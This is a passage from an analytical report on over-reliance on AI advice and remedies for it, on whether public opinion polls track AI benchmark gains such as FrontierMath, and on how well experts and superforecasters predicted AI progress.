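However, people who are easily influenced by AI do not necessarily rely on it at the right times. In the experiment with fixed advice that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, people differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in the quality of their own judgement. Someone who defers readily will score well with an accurate tool and badly with a poor one, even though their own skill is unchanged. A survey could correctly identify that person as trusting without showing whether the trust helps them.

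People can also be badly wrong about their own results. In the German campus study by Hümmer and colleagues, belief that the answer was right exceeded actual accuracy by 34.6 percentage points on the hardest problem. This figure is very rough because that round had only 23 people, and only those who had used ChatGPT rated their answers. The METR trial is stronger evidence of the same kind of mistake because it timed each programmer both with and without AI, assigned at random.

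Reliance can also change when trust does not. Dietvorst's participants, for example, used a model more because they could adjust it. A better test would measure how much people say they trust a tool, how often they accept its right answers, and how often they accept its wrong ones. Few of these studies measured all three.

### Remedies

Telling Steyvers's participants how sure the AI was helped them recognise doubtful answers but did not improve their decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. These displays probably work best when people can also consult another source, such as a reference book or a colleague.

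The evidence conflicts on whether it helps when an AI explains its answers. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave them. The researchers call that finding exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, so an explanation is more useful when it gives the reader something to check, such as a page number or a line in a test result.

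Designers can also make people stop and think by delaying the AI's advice or by asking people for their own answer first. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that such methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that competes for users has little reason to adopt them.

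The Pakistani doctors still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors with the same limitation. METR's staff gave lower estimates of AI's benefits than anyone else, and may have learned to do so from evidence about their own errors. METR thinks this is the most likely explanation, but the staff may simply do different work.

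Dividing up the work looks more promising than asking a person to approve or reject everything. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task. This finding is also exploratory, and the 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. It is consistent with the earlier calculation in which a reviewer makes a good tool's answers worse, since people who work only on the parts they do better have fewer chances to change the tool's correct answers.

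People don't need to judge the AI's output to catch some errors. UNC Law Library reports that one American state's court rules now require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist. Software can check this, and Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for it. As with a machine-checked proof, the result doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts the AI. But a brief that cites only real cases can still make an argument that hurts the client, and someone who knows the law has to notice that.

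## Whether attitudes follow measured capability

Someone who misjudges many of an AI tool's answers may still notice over a year or two that it has improved. If attitudes depended mainly on what AI can do, they should have changed a great deal since 2024.

FrontierMath, a test of several hundred original mathematics problems, shows one of the steepest improvements. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, the best score rose from about 2 percent in late 2024 to 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a score of 94 percent by September 2026. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, going from 51 percent to 50 and then 52, according to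 Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The growth in concern that the title refers to happened almost entirely before 2024.

Part of the improvement in the FrontierMath score comes from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a new version in June 2026 fixed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the correction raised scores across the board but left the models' rankings much the same. Scores presumably rose because the old version had marked some right answers wrong. But the old version also showed a large improvement, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50 percent on it.

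OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of the solutions, but that access does not seem to explain its model's record. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42 percent of the problems whose solutions Epoch AI had kept back and 52 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why three yearly figures settle little

Concern stayed flat in Pew's polls, but three polls are too few to show whether capability affects it. The correlation between the three FrontierMath scores and the three concern figures is 0.58, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. If Pew had found 50 percent in 2026 instead of 52, the correlation would be −0.82. Pew questioned 5,410 adults in 2024, and with samples of that size chance alone can move the figure by two points, so the same public opinion could have produced a strong correlation in either direction.

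More yearly figures would be of limited help in showing whether attitudes follow capability. AI's scores rise every year, but the number of people who use AI, the amount companies spend on it and the number of data centres also rise. Anything else that rises steadily will correlate with all of them. The United States also changed presidents during this period, and Democrats and Republicans reacted differently.

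A flat line doesn't rule out an effect either. If better AI reassures 10 people in 100 and alarms another 10, a fifth of the public has reacted but the total is unchanged. Since 2023, concern has risen among young adults and fallen among people aged 50 to 64, so something like this may have happened. Opinion may also take time to change. Pew conducted its latest survey on 22–28 June 2026, before September's scores and the mathematical proofs that followed.

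### Whether the public notices the improvement

People's judgments of what AI can do should follow measured capability more closely than their feelings about it do. In both 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. The share who said "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but stayed about the same for recommending whom to hire. The share who said "better" hardly changed for most tasks, though it rose from 26 to 29 percent for helping students with homework or studying.

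Americans noticed an improvement, but the shift was only about two points a year. The answer options may not capture all of it, because a person who thought AI was far worse than a doctor in 2023 and only slightly worse in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

It is also hard to say how much opinion should have changed, because there is no agreed score comparing AI with an ordinary professional on any of these tasks. The experiment by Bean and colleagues gives some support to the public's caution about medical advice, since people who consulted chatbots did worse than those who didn't. The driving question concerns a different technology from chatbots, and many Americans have never ridden in a driverless car.

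Approval of AI did not rise with its perceived capability. In the same Gallup surveys, the share of people who said AI does more harm than good was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose. Gallup questioned different people each time, so the surveys can't show whether the people who came to think better of AI's abilities also came to expect job losses.

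YouGov asks Americans twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) calls it one of the few sources that allow comparisons over time. But because the question sets no deadline, someone who once expected this next century and now expects it next year would answer yes both times, and the results would not show that large change. The word "robots" may also make people think of machines with arms rather than a chatbot that proves theorems.

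### One-year forecasts were mostly close

Forecasts are easier to check than feelings because they include a number and a date. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how well AI would do on five tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Task | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
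| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks remarkably accurate, but some forecasters had a much better starting point than 2 percent, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24 percent around the time people were making their forecasts. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld and too high for SWE-Bench Verified.

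The forecasters were far from typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their success shows that someone who followed AI closely could predict a year's progress fairly well, but it doesn't show that many people did.

The forecasters did worse at predicting how the world would respond. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. They were mostly right about AI's abilities and still overestimated how much the public would react. Epoch AI suspects that many of them picked a small round number for the survey question, so the error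 may not reveal much about their reasoning.

### Longer forecasts were much too low

Forecasts for later years have fared worse, especially in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began asking 339 experts for regular predictions about AI, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts expected AI to reach 90 percent by then, but it passed that mark more than three years early.

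The median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 percent. AI had done so by November 2026, with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

AI researchers had been even more doubtful. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem of this kind was about 2054, some 28 years after it happened. Todd, who writes about AI and was more optimistic than most, had given a 7 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

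The exact year of 2054 is somewhat uncertain. In earlier rounds of this survey, researchers gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A median of 2054 also allows some chance of success much sooner. But neither point is likely to explain most of a 28-year error.

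Todd scored many other forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast that AI would score 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

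Todd attributes this to people misreading the early part of a curve. A rise from 2 to 4 percent can reflect as much progress as one from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points will soon predict scores that are far too low.

An earlier tournament shows the same tendency. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the questions. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

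General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Superforecasters' skill at forecasting politics apparently gave them no advantage in predicting AI.

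### How general the underestimation is

Checking forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look too pessimistic. By October 2026, a forecast of 75 percent by 2030 could already have proved too low, but a forecast of 99 percent by 2030 could not yet have proved too high, because four years remained. The 2025 tests in Epoch AI's comparison don't have this problem, since all the forecasts' deadlines had passed, and their results were more mixed.

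The forecasting errors are also not fully independent, because FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problem are all mathematics. A forecaster who misjudged how fast AI would improve at mathematics would be wrong about all three. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, as Todd acknowledges.

Some forecasts were too high or about right. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast of 15 people for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 66 percent, about 25 points above the result. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 AI researchers' 2016 predictions for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay, and judged them "just right" overall.

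*Introducing LEAP* reported the project's best-known figure, that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that this summary misreported the answers. The experts had predicted what share of LEAP's own panelists would choose "rapid" to describe the state of AI in 2030, which is not the same as the probability that the description will be true.

### Who changed their expectations

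People who underestimate AI can still learn from what they see. Researchers' expectations moved sharply after ChatGPT's release. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The later survey had nearly four times as many participants, so some of the difference could reflect who answered.

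LEAP is a better test because it surveys the same people again. In April and May 2026, it repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

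| Group | Expected importance, 2025 | Expected importance, 2026 | Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks | Expect AI to be good for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 2037 | 42.0% |

The task column refers to work that takes a human expert at least eight hours and that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Superforecasters had changed their forecasts the most and now expected AI to reach this level sooner than the experts did. The public's forecasts had barely changed, possibly because most people never hear of the test results that experts and superforecasters follow.

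Answers changed only modestly, even among people who follow AI closely. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15 percent went up by more than a point and 11 percent went down by more than that. The survey came before most of the mathematical results of 2026.

In the last column, people who expect more from AI also seem to expect more good from it. But LEAP's public sample is probably unusual, because it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research. Pew found in February that only 16 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over 20 years. In LEAP's public sample, 42 percent expected a positive effect on the country, though differences in the questions may also explain some of the gap.

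AI Digest's forecasters are an exception. They expected AI to advance very fast, but three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that machines better than people at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People who think highly of AI's abilities can therefore be hopeful or fearful about it.

### People who see the scores

Opinions seem to follow capability more closely when people can check the results in their own field. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition that summer, and in another test their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled people.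 De Neufville has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, which is a reason to treat his opinion with caution, but anyone can check the rankings.

Mathematicians' behaviour changed even faster. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers posted online that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians disclosing their AI use more often, because the Leiden Declaration was asking them to do so at about the same time.

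### Why opinion might lag behind ability

Most people have less contact with the best AI than mathematicians do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to selected organisations and then to paying users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. People with free accounts were still judging an older model, and about half of American adults don't use chatbots at all. This could explain why attitudes would lag behind capability by several months. It explains three years of steady concern less well, because the free tools of 2026 are also much better than those of 2023.

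AI's abilities are also uneven. The same announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest section of FrontierMath but 72.6 percent on a test of ordinary computer tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the model set a record on a combined measure of mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software. Someone who watches such a model fail to update customer records does not learn from that how good it is at advanced mathematics.

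Errors may also stay in people's minds long after they become rare. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day and notices every mistake. If the chatbot improves from 90 to 99 percent right, its mistakes fall from 30 a month to 3, but the person can still truthfully tell a pollster that it got something wrong this month. If people react to a chatbot's errors as participants in Dietvorst's experiments reacted to a model's errors, a few memorable failures could offset many good answers.

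### What the tests leave out

People who are unimpressed by high scores may have a point, because a test can show what AI is able to do without showing how reliably it does it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found that models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once, but the best score on a single run was 29 percent, which is closer to what a user who asks once gets.

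The result also depends on how the testers set up the model. OpenAI reported 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent with the test organisers' standard software. It is not obvious which score attitudes should follow.

FrontierMath also includes only questions with a definite answer that a computer can verify. Few people need such answers, and many everyday requests are vague or depend on facts that the user forgot to mention. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, which is evidence against his claim about usefulness. But some of that money may reflect what businesses hope AI will do for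 them rather than what it already does.

### Rising expectations

People may also keep raising the standard for AI. In February 2026, the best models solved five or six of the ten research problems in First Proof. In June, the best model solved six or seven in a second set, which Howlett reported under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). A few years earlier, few people would have thought to grade a computer on proving new results from mathematicians' own research.

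Rising expectations would explain why ratings can stay flat while the tools improve, because a tool that improves exactly as fast as people expect may never seem to get better. But one headline is weak evidence of them, and a score of six or seven out of ten is about a C– in an American school anyway.

This explanation fits poorly with LEAP's public respondents, whose expectations hardly rose. They could still have become more demanding about the tools they use every day, but LEAP's question about 2040 would not measure that.

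### When greater ability lowers approval

Seeing how good AI is may not make people like it more, though the explanations so far assume it would. A copywriter who laughs at a chatbot's bad advertisements has reason to worry when it starts writing good ones. Concern about jobs has risen in both Pew's and Gallup's polls, and heavy users, who know the tools best, are as worried about jobs as people who don't use them. Many Americans also think that the people who lead AI development don't represent their interests, and a more capable model gives those people more power.

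This is the best explanation for approval, because it accounts for the young adults who use AI most and have turned against it. It explains little about trust in AI's answers, which probably depends more on errors and uneven performance. A single explanation would probably not cover both approval and trust, since a person can become more confident in AI's answers while growing more worried about the company that sells it.

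LEAP's results don't fit this view well, because the groups that expected faster progress were also more hopeful. But experts and superforecasters may have less to fear from AI, or may simply enjoy new technology. Comparing groups can't show how an office worker would react to suddenly learning how capable AI had become.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test each explanation by changing one thing at a time for a random half of the participants, or by measuring something that current polls leave out.

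| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People judge older tools | Give half of a group of free users the best model for several months | They rate AI's abilities higher than the other half do |
| Vivid errors outweigh good answers | Give two groups equally accurate tools, one of which makes more absurd mistakes | The group with the absurd mistakes trusts its tool less |
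| Benchmarks miss everyday reliability | Score AI every month on tasks that ordinary users bring to it | Trust follows this score more closely than it follows FrontierMath |
| Expectations rise with ability | Record what people expect of a tool before each new version | Satisfaction depends on the gap between expectation and performance |
| Ability threatens jobs and concentrates power | Show half the participants convincing evidence of what AI can do | They rate its abilities higher but approve of it less |

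The last experiment is the cheapest, and it would be most informative if the researchers also varied who benefits. Some participants could read that a capable AI system will replace staff, and others that it will shorten their working week at the same pay. If both groups rated the system's abilities equally highly but approval rose in one and fell in the other, capability alone could not explain the difference.

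Such experiments mostly capture first reactions, which may fade. To see lasting changes, pollsters would need to question the same people every month or two, before and after major releases, and ask which tools they had used in between. LEAP already surveys its panel monthly. METR published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May 2026, three days before one of LEAP's surveys closed, that exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. That left too little time to detect a change of mind, and many participants may not have heard the news.
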